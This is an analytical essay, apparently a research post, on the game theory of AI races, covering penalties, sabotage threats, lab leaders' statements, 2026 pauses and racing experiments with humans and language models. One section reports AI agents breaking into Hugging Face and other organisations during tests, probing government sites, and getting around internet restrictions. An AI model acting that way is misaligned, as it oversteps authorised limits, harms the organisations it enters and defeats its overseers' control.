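The cross effect is c, so slowing is a strategic complement whenever acceleration carries any shared danger. Despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, is larger than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, that gain is 2. If c is 1, the payoffs are R = 6, S = 3, T = 7 and P = 5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 3, which is the same stag hunt as in the earlier table of games.

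If its rival accelerates, a country loses 2 by keeping to the baseline, however large c is, because c cancels out of S − P. The shared catastrophe cancelled out in the same way in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That paper criticises RAND's model for describing the moment before the race begins, when a country can still expect its rival to hold back, rather than a race already under way.

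RAND then accounts for the years before AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI isn't developed, in which case both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. These returns count p/(1 − p) times in the total. If a round is a year and p is 0.9, the total includes nine years' worth of these returns.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, where c is 1, joint restraint becomes stable if it gives each country a payoff at least 0.11 a year higher than accelerating alone would. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any given year, the payoff has to be at least 1 a year higher. But long timelines can also make restraint harder. If accelerating alone gives a payoff 0.2 a year higher than joint restraint, nine years of that advantage raise the temptation to defect from 1 to 2.8.

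The cross effect in interim returns is also multiplied by p/(1 − p). With c = 1 and p = 0.9, a yearly cross effect below −0.11 makes slowing a substitute overall. The effect could be that negative if, for instance, a country that accelerated alone could win most of the export market. If AGI is distant, the answer therefore depends more on the ordinary economics of AI and less on the shared danger.

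RAND lists several assumptions that could change these results if relaxed. One is that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If the danger instead lowers each country's payoff by c1 when one country accelerates and by c2 when both do, the cross effect becomes 2·c1 − c2, which gives the same condition as in the earlier model of catastrophe risk. RAND also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. Finally, it assumes that governments choose the pace, although companies do most of the AI development in the United States.

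### Laggards, sabotage and reassurance

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is the study mentioned earlier in which some trailing states hold back. It also finds that a trailing state will gamble on an unsafe technology if it is highly hostile to the leader and not too far behind. In that case the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up, because it no longer needs to skimp on safety.

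Whether a laggard gambles on an unsafe system can depend on both its hostility towards the leader and its own capability. Suppose it rates the harm from a disaster at 1 and the harm from defeat at e, which rises with hostility. If it waits, it loses for certain. If it deploys an unsafe system, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 per cent chance of losing anyway. Its expected harm from deploying is 0.2 + 0.4e, which is less than e when e is above one-third. If the laggard were less capable and had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, e would have to be above two-thirds for the gamble to be better than waiting.

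Hostility mainly lowers S, the laggard's payoff from holding back while the leader goes ahead. It can also lower R, the laggard's payoff from a joint slowdown, if the leader would still be on course to win. A lower S raises the cross effect and a lower R reduces it, so hostility makes a laggard more dangerous but doesn't determine whether slowing is a strategic complement.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when states are holding back from the riskiest systems, making those systems somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy them, which offsets some or all of the gain in safety.

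#### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to attack a rival's project before it can give the rival dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could begin with covert tampering, such as corrupting a model's training data, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and can restrain states without long treaty negotiations.

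*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to work, because militaries want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger a halt and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

The threat of attack lowers T, because a state that races alone may lose its project. It also raises S, because the state that held back can now stop its rival. Suppose the payoffs without the threat are R = 0, S = −1.4, T = 0.5 and P = −0.45, as in the earlier catastrophe model at a risk of 5 per cent. Suppose also that a state that holds back attacks a rival that races alone, and that the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A successful attack ends the project and leaves each side with a loss from the attack and any retaliation, while a failed attack leaves the payoffs unchanged. P is assumed to stay the same, because Katzke and Futerman thought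 that a state that hoped to win the race might not attack.

| | S | T | R − T | S − P | Cross effect | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sabotage | −1.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.95 | +0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Cheap sabotage (each side loses 0.2) | −0.44 | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.05 | Harmony |
| Costly sabotage (each side loses 1.0) | −1.08 | −0.70 | +0.70 | −0.63 | +1.33 | Stag hunt |

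If sabotage does little harm to either side, it almost removes the complementarity, because a state that can reliably stop its rival has little reason to care what the rival chooses. More harmful sabotage strengthens the complementarity, because a state then has good reason not to race alone but would rather race than attack if its rival races. If an attack lowered each side's payoff by more than 1.4, the restrained state would prefer to let its rival race, so nobody would believe its threat to attack.

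So it matters how easy AI projects are to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protecting them is impractical, because building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still get in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that projects will stay vulnerable. They think that if states learned to protect projects from hackers and spies, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Such protection would move the situation from the second row of the table to the third or beyond.

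If racing states attacked each other as well, P would also change, and it could rise or fall, because each state would risk losing its own project but might avoid the consequences of its rival's.

#### Promising not to dominate

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers reassurance instead of threats. To make a preventive war less likely, the United States could try to convince its adversaries that it would not endanger their survival, even with overwhelming AI. Researchers' estimates of how likely such a war is vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

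Reassurance would also change the rival's payoffs. In the example above, losing to the other side lowers a player's payoff by 1. If a credible promise from the United States halved that to 0.5, the rival's loss from slowing while the United States raced would fall from 0.95 to about 0.71. The rival's gain from racing alone would stay at 0.5, because the promise would not change its own ambitions. The cross effect would therefore fall from 0.45 to about 0.21.

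Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making the promise believable. A country could gain far more from breaking it than it would lose in reputation, so an aggressive government might wait until it had the advantage and then break it. The officials who made the promise might also change their minds or leave office. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when adversaries are unsure whether dominance is possible, because then it only has to reduce their fear somewhat.

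### Penalties and subsidies for firms

A government that regulates firms can change their payoffs directly. The simplest way is to penalize racing regardless of what a firm's rivals do. Like the government payment for slowing in the earlier examples, this penalty doesn't change the cross effect, because it lowers T and P by the same amount.

A penalty that depends on what rivals do works differently. The table shows three kinds of penalty for two firms with the same payoffs as before (R = 0, S = −1.4, T = 0.5 and P = −0.45).

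| Who pays | Penalty | R − T | S − P | Cross effect | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | −0.50 | −0.95 | +0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Any firm that races | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.35 | +0.45 | Stag hunt |
| Any firm that races | 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.05 | +0.45 | Harmony |
| Only a firm that races alone | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.95 | +1.05 | Stag hunt |
| Only a firm that races alone | 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.95 | +1.45 | Stag hunt |
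| Both firms, only if both race | 0.6 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Both firms, only if both race | 1.0 | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.55 | Chicken |

An unconditional penalty of 0.6 is enough to make a joint slowdown possible, but each firm has to be at least 78 per cent sure that the other will slow. At 1.0, neither firm needs to trust the other. At 0.725, a firm that thinks its rival equally likely to slow or race is indifferent between the two, so under the global-games rule firms would switch from racing to slowing at that penalty.

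A penalty on lone racers strengthens the complementarity most, but no such penalty can make it worthwhile for a firm to slow first. With a penalty of 0.6, a firm must be about 90 per cent sure that its rival will slow before it does so itself. Liability law could work like such a penalty if courts judged a developer's care by industry custom, because racing would then be negligent if all other developers were cautious but normal practice if none were. A bonus that firms receive only if they all slow has the same effect on the gains from slowing.

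The penalty in the last two rows might come from a regulator that intervenes only when the whole industry is moving too fast. Compensating a firm that slows while its rival races raises S, which changes the gains in the same way. In this example, compensation intended to protect responsible firms therefore makes slowing a strategic substitute. If the compensation is large enough, one firm will slow and the other will race.

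Some international bargains are designed so that one side holds back while the other continues. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can end a race without the two sides ever slowing together, so a prediction that both will switch at a single danger level wouldn't apply to it.

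*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends private liability and sharing the prize. In its two-player model, liability equal to twice each player's loss from a catastrophe stops players from deploying systems that they expect to do them more harm than good. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, but the paper argues that the prospect of liability still deters a developer, who can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. That seems right for smaller disasters. For extinction, the penalty has to come before deployment, for example as a fine for releasing an uncertified system.

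Prize-sharing reduces the temptation to win. In RAND's example with c = 1, the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. If the winner had to give the loser more than 2, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which a joint slowdown is stable, and the cross effect would still be 1. But as long as winning is worth more than losing, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too, so only something like a direct penalty can make it worthwhile to slow down alone.

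### Rules that stop at the border

A national penalty binds only the firms within that country's reach. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a sovereign state's borders. If the United States alone imposed the penalty of 1.0, its firms would slow while Chinese firms would not, and the country as a whole would receive S instead of P. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objects to a moratorium on these grounds. A government that thinks S is below P will therefore hesitate to impose a penalty, even one that all its own firms would accept.

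A government could avoid that risk by passing a penalty that takes effect only when the other country has passed an equivalent one. If both pass such laws, both slow and each gets R. If only one does, its law stays dormant and both keep racing, so each gets P. A country that prefers R to P therefore can't end up worse off by passing the law, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Enforcement would be harder, because in a prisoner's dilemma each government would still like its own firms to race while the other's obeyed, and would be tempted to overlook violations. Each country would need to monitor the other's data centres.

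Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect code on site and report only whether a facility was obeying the rules, without revealing its secrets. They call this idea speculative.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Neither government had imposed anything like these penalties by early October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Within days, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026).

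The voluntary accord does not bind Chinese developers, and it penalises racing only through embarrassment. In the example above, the embarrassment would have to outweigh the whole gain from racing alone, 0.5, for a joint slowdown to hold. The auditors might matter more. If they reported on unreleased systems, rivals would learn sooner that a firm had sped up, and Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection makes pacing easier to sustain. If racing alone embarrasses a firm more than racing when everyone else does, the accord also lowers T more than P, which slightly strengthens the complementarity.

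The United States and China also agreed in September to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would make the damaging kind of sabotage less likely. The channel and the talks don't change what a country gains by racing, but they could change what each side believes. RAND argues that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger and ways to verify commitments, and talks might eventually produce both.

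For now, the American government's public statements point away from restraint. Trump promised in the same week never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In a stag hunt, a Chinese official who took him at his word would consider American restraint unlikely and would therefore race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C have been rising, and cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers and new safety institutes. Much of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, the Leuven group concedes that investment levels and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

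China's payoffs may differ from America's. RAND notes that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China has less to gain by being first, so its T is lower, and it could be in a stag hunt while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. China would then race only because the United States does, and a penalty that slowed American firms might be enough to slow both countries. There is little evidence for this, and some against it. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. If the American government slowed its firms expecting China to slow too, and China kept racing, the United States would get S.

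## What developers have said and done, and what experiments show

Outsiders can't see developers' payoffs, so they have to infer from behaviour whether slowing is a strategic complement or substitute. If a developer became more willing to slow because a rival had slowed, that would be evidence of complementarity. A slowdown that follows a rival's doesn't count if both developers were reacting to the same incident, or if the second slowed to protect itself.

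### How to recognise complementarity from outside

When a laboratory pauses after an accident with one of its models, its rival learns something about the danger and also faces a slower competitor. As in the earlier example of an alarming incident, the news alone may lead the rival to pause too, even if the two laboratories' slowdowns are strategic substitutes.

If the first laboratory slows for a reason unrelated to danger, such as late chip deliveries, a fire in a data centre or a copyright injunction, the rival learns nothing new about danger. It also has no act of restraint to reciprocate. Any change in its willingness to slow then comes from the cross effect.

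If the rival doesn't respond, that proves little, because a developer in prisoner's dilemma A keeps racing even though slowing is a strategic complement. An observer would need to find a developer that is nearly indifferent between racing and slowing, or measure small changes in speed. Model releases are a poor measure of speed because laboratories decide what to train months in advance. The computing power used for training would be a better measure, but outsiders rarely know it.

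The conditions for ending a pause can also indicate why a developer paused. A developer that stopped to repair its own security should resume when it has made the repairs, whatever its rivals are doing, while one that stopped because its rivals had stopped should resume if they do.

### What the heads of the laboratories said

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

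Hassabis's statement comes closer to reporting a best response than any other public statement by a laboratory head discussed here, but it can be read in two ways. He may have meant that Google DeepMind would rather pause than race if its rivals had paused, which is R > T. Or he may have meant that he would support a pause that bound everyone, which is only R > P. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, he and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also insisted that they couldn't slow down alone, which suggests P > S.

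On the first reading, Hassabis is in a stag hunt and slowing is a complement for him. On the second, his answers would fit any prisoner's dilemma, including dilemma B, where the cross effect is −2. Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone, but that description fits a stag hunt equally well.

Hassabis and Amodei also appeared together on a panel, and the World Economic Forum published a machine-made transcript. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, but "would require some coordination". When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition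 would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

Amodei was therefore describing two games. His emphasis on enforcement suggests that he sees the game with China as a prisoner's dilemma, since an agreement needs enforcing only if one side would gain by breaking it. In a stag hunt, each side would keep the agreement as long as it could see the other doing so. His confidence about Hassabis could mean that the two labs are in a stag hunt, or that they could punish each other for cheating.

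His argument about chips also implies that Anthropic would become more willing to slow if export controls slowed Chinese developers. That prediction comes close to passing the test for complementarity. The controls would provide no new evidence about how dangerous AI is, so if Anthropic did become more willing to slow, American slowing would be a complement to Chinese slowing. A sceptic would want to see Anthropic actually slow, because a company that hopes to weaken its foreign rivals has a reason to make the same argument whether or not it intends to slow.

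Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with Hassabis's answer about a pause and add that Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." They take the quotation from Transformer. But the two remarks come from different sessions, and the World Economic Forum transcript attributes the second to Hassabis. That remark was a response to the moderator's suggestion that everyone should hope AI takes longer to arrive. It shows a wish for more time, which most people who fear a race would share whether or not slowing is a strategic complement.

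### The July letter and the September essay

On 28 July 2026, staff of several competing companies published "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

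A signatory may want the option of a joint slowdown without wanting one now, so a signature doesn't establish even that R > P. The signatories also acted together, so their signatures can't show how one company responds to another. The letter could still matter if it made each company think the others were more likely to slow, but that would help only if slowing is a strategic complement.

Some OpenAI employees went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Alex Zhao, a research scientist at the company, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Both statements favor a joint slowdown over a joint race.

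According to Axios, one obstacle is that American laboratories and officials fear that slowing alone would give China the lead, which is again P > S. Another is that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth depends on those shares. If a joint slowdown caused a crash but a pause by one laboratory did not, the crash would lower only R, reducing both the cross effect and the appeal of an agreement.

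On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to slowing down. It therefore seems to think that transparency is worthwhile even if no one else follows, but that slowing down is worthwhile only if others do too.

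The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier and pledged to match the commitment to evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow, and pointed to Meta's delay of a model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

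In effect, Zuckerberg's position is that each company should hold back when its own product isn't ready. This is the private-risk case, where a developer's reason to slow doesn't depend on its rivals. Musk gave up nothing by making his endorsement. Baliga and Morris's result implies that such an endorsement carries little information if the speaker gains from rivals' restraint even while racing himself.

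Altman's pledge is better evidence because evaluators can embarrass or delay a company, and because he made it after Anthropic had moved. But he matched Anthropic on transparency, not on slowing. Refusing would also have made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide, and both companies had already had serious incidents with their own models. If the evaluators eventually report how much computing power each laboratory devotes to training, they could provide some of the missing evidence on slowing.

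### What the written policies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

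The change suggests that Anthropic thinks a developer that slows alone in a close race loses too much. It is much weaker evidence about complementarity, which depends on how a developer responds to its rival's current speed rather than to the size of its lead. In the earlier logistic example, a leader that slows alone loses 23 percentage points of market share if it started one unit ahead, but only 7 if it started three units ahead. A leader with a large lead could therefore accept a pause even while its rival races at full speed.

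A rival that slows down can make such a pause more likely by letting Anthropic build a lead. But if two equally advanced laboratories slow by the same amount, neither gains a lead, so the clause gives neither a reason to go on to a full pause. A promise to pause if named rivals pause would be much closer to the conditional willingness that a stag hunt requires.

Other companies' policies have referred to rivals more directly. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some protective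 measures would be much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

Both clauses follow the weakest-link rule. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a developer prevents less harm by restricting its own. These clauses are the clearest statements of complementarity in the companies' policies, but they apply to the strength of safeguards, not the pace of development. A developer could keep strict safeguards on each model and still release new models as fast as it can. The clauses also mainly explain when a company may weaken its safeguards, and don't oblige it to strengthen them when a rival does. They may not be permanent either, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

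### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later suspended for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepared its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra*, its September account of the period, OpenAI says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

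Three days after that run resumed, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had its own reason to act, so the dates alone don't show that it was following OpenAI. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI was also dealing with its own failures, and the two companies could learn from each other's.

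OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites during the summer. On either account, OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of its own systems. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

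OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident of having additional safeguards, and it did not make resumption depend on what Anthropic or Google did. By the test described above, this suggests that OpenAI paused to protect itself rather than to respond to rivals.

The rivals' behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. If slowing were a strategic substitute, we would expect rivals to exploit OpenAI's pause. The dates alone don't show that they did, because neither company could have developed a frontier model in the few days after OpenAI's agents got loose. To detect a response, we would need to know whether either company brought a launch forward or moved computing power into training after it learned of the pause.

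Security failures best explain these pauses, but they may not be the only cause. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed at the end of September that the agency was investigating the leading laboratories, so a company that did not pause after an incident risked greater legal trouble. Publicity may also have mattered, since companies that sell to banks and governments benefit from looking careful.

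None of this is evidence against complementarity either, because a company that has just lost control of its agents might stop whether the cross effect is +3 or −3. The pauses show that frontier developers will sometimes slow alone for a few weeks. The simplest catastrophe model, with no private costs, does not predict this at any risk below 100%.

### People playing an AI race

Experimenters can set the payoffs, which observers of real AI labs have to guess. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each played a company competing against one other participant and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

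A Safe choice advanced a player by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points earned along the way. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

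In a single round, playing Safe earns 1.4 points less than playing Unsafe whatever the other player does, so the cross effect within a round is zero. The race as a whole is different, because the prize is far larger than the round payoffs. The next table uses Domingos and Han's expected payoffs for players who choose the same action in every round. The last column shows the share of participants' choices from the second round onwards that were Unsafe.

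| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Safe alone (S) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Cross effect | Game | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | +5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | +32.2 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | +48.2 | Stag hunt | 56% |

Over the whole race, playing Safe is therefore a strategic complement, with a cross effect of 53.6 times the maximum risk. The cross effect arises because the harm is the loss of everything the winner has earned, and an Unsafe player has more to lose after beating a Safe rival than after tying with an Unsafe one. The private harm in an earlier example had no cross effect because its size was fixed.

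Participants chose Unsafe equally often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent (the last two rows). If they had simply chosen between the two fixed plans, the difference should have been large. At 60 per cent, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will, while at 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough. The lack of a difference contradicted one of the predictions that Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Their other main prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would matter, also failed.

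One possible reason is that players can do better than either fixed plan. A player who plays Unsafe once at the start and Safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of one who always plays Safe, and so takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the chance of a setback from doing this is only 6.7 per cent. Once players can use such strategies, therefore, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

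Participants did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was only 10 per cent. But Domingos and Han added that version later, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the version with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference in choices was no longer statistically significant when Domingos and Han controlled for nationality, other personal characteristics and the course of the race.

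#### Copying the rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the race was about level and a participant had just played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Its estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

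Copying the rival looks like complementarity, but the payoffs within a round give players no reason to do it. Participants may have been punishing recklessness or imitating it. They may also have expected the rival to keep playing Unsafe, which is a sound reason to do the same over the whole race. The experiment can't separate these motives. A new version could do so by having a computer occasionally force a player's move at random and tell the opponent that it had, since the opponent would have no reason to retaliate against a forced move.

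The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and the effect is significant when they include a participant's first choice (p = 0.048) but not when they leave it out (p = 0.113). It also applies to rounds that follow Safe choices by both players. After a participant had played Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. Laggards may take risks out of desperation, as some of the models of states suggest, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

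### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Han and Domingos, had language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. The main comparison covers seven models, with 60 player records for each. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Among the models, GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17 per cent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time.

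Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was another copy facing the same risk, so the two usually made the same move without either responding to the other. As a result, a statistical model that predicted Opus's moves relied heavily on the opponent's previous move, which could be mistaken for evidence of strategic complementarity. The same pattern would appear if two laboratories paused after the same alarming incident.

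It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after another move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed.

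The stronger models may keep track better, but they too were very sensitive to instructions. In the models tested for this, describing the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human participants, measured risk tolerance made almost no difference. Results like these are some evidence of how a prompt steers a model, but very little evidence of how an AI company's managers would respond to a rival.

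Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. By their formula for the round payoffs, playing Safe is a slight strategic substitute in these races:

| Players | Gain from playing Safe if no rival does | Gain if all rivals do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −1.33 | −1.38 |
| 5 | −1.23 | −1.29 |

The reason is the same as in the market with four equal developers, where a developer gains most from racing when all the others have slowed. The rates of Unsafe play showed no steady trend as players were added. For GPT-5-nano, they were 16 per cent with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The gains differ very little compared with a prize of 100 points, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models would respond to a change in the cross effect. Adding players also changed the length of the prompt and the odds of winning.

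### An experiment that varies the cross effect

Neither experiment varies the cross effect on its own. Changing the maximum risk in the two-player race also changes how attractive Unsafe play is against any given rival. A cleaner design would keep the payoffs from a joint slowdown and a joint race the same, and change only the payoffs when one player slows alone. Participants would play one round with a stranger after being told how likely that stranger was to slow. The experimenters could set this probability by having a computer choose some of the moves.

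| Version | R | S | T | P | Gain from slowing if the rival slows with probability 20% | Gain if the probability is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| No cross effect | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitutes | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, people who respond to the cross effect should slow more often when the rival has an 80 per cent chance of slowing than when it has a 20 per cent chance. In the last version, they should slow less often. The middle version measures other influences, because participants' own payoffs there give them no reason to prefer either action. If they still slow more when the rival probably will, they are imitating or being fair. Without that comparison, an experimenter could easily mistake conformity for complementarity.

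In a second stage, experimenters could give each participant a fairly precise private estimate of the danger. They could then test global-games theory's prediction that participants will switch choices at a common point when those choices are complements, but not when they are substitutes.

The design should also make the catastrophe harm both companies. In Domingos and Han's race, a setback hurts only the winner, so the safest position is just behind a reckless rival. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the best strategy among those they studied starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe opponent, so it stays just behind and never faces the risk. If the leader's failure destroyed both companies, staying behind would offer no protection.

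A shared loss can even reverse the sign of the cross effect. Suppose that any Unsafe player who wins or ties can cause a catastrophe that wipes out both players' earnings, and that when two Unsafe players tie, each independently has the maximum probability of causing it. The whole-race payoffs then give these cross effects:

| Maximum risk | Setback hits only the careless winner | Catastrophe hits both players |
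| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| 10% | +5.4 | −0.2 |
| 60% | +32.2 | +19.1 |
| 90% | +48.2 | +47.0 |

With a private setback, Safe choices are strategic complements at every level of risk. With this kind of shared catastrophe, they are very slight substitutes when the maximum risk is below about 13 per cent. This is because a second Unsafe player adds almost as much danger as the first, and the earnings at stake differ between the four outcomes. Many developers who expect AI to go well would put the risk below that level.

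People may also behave differently when their recklessness can ruin someone else. Some would take more care out of concern for the other player, and others might see little point in restraint if a rival could ruin them anyway.
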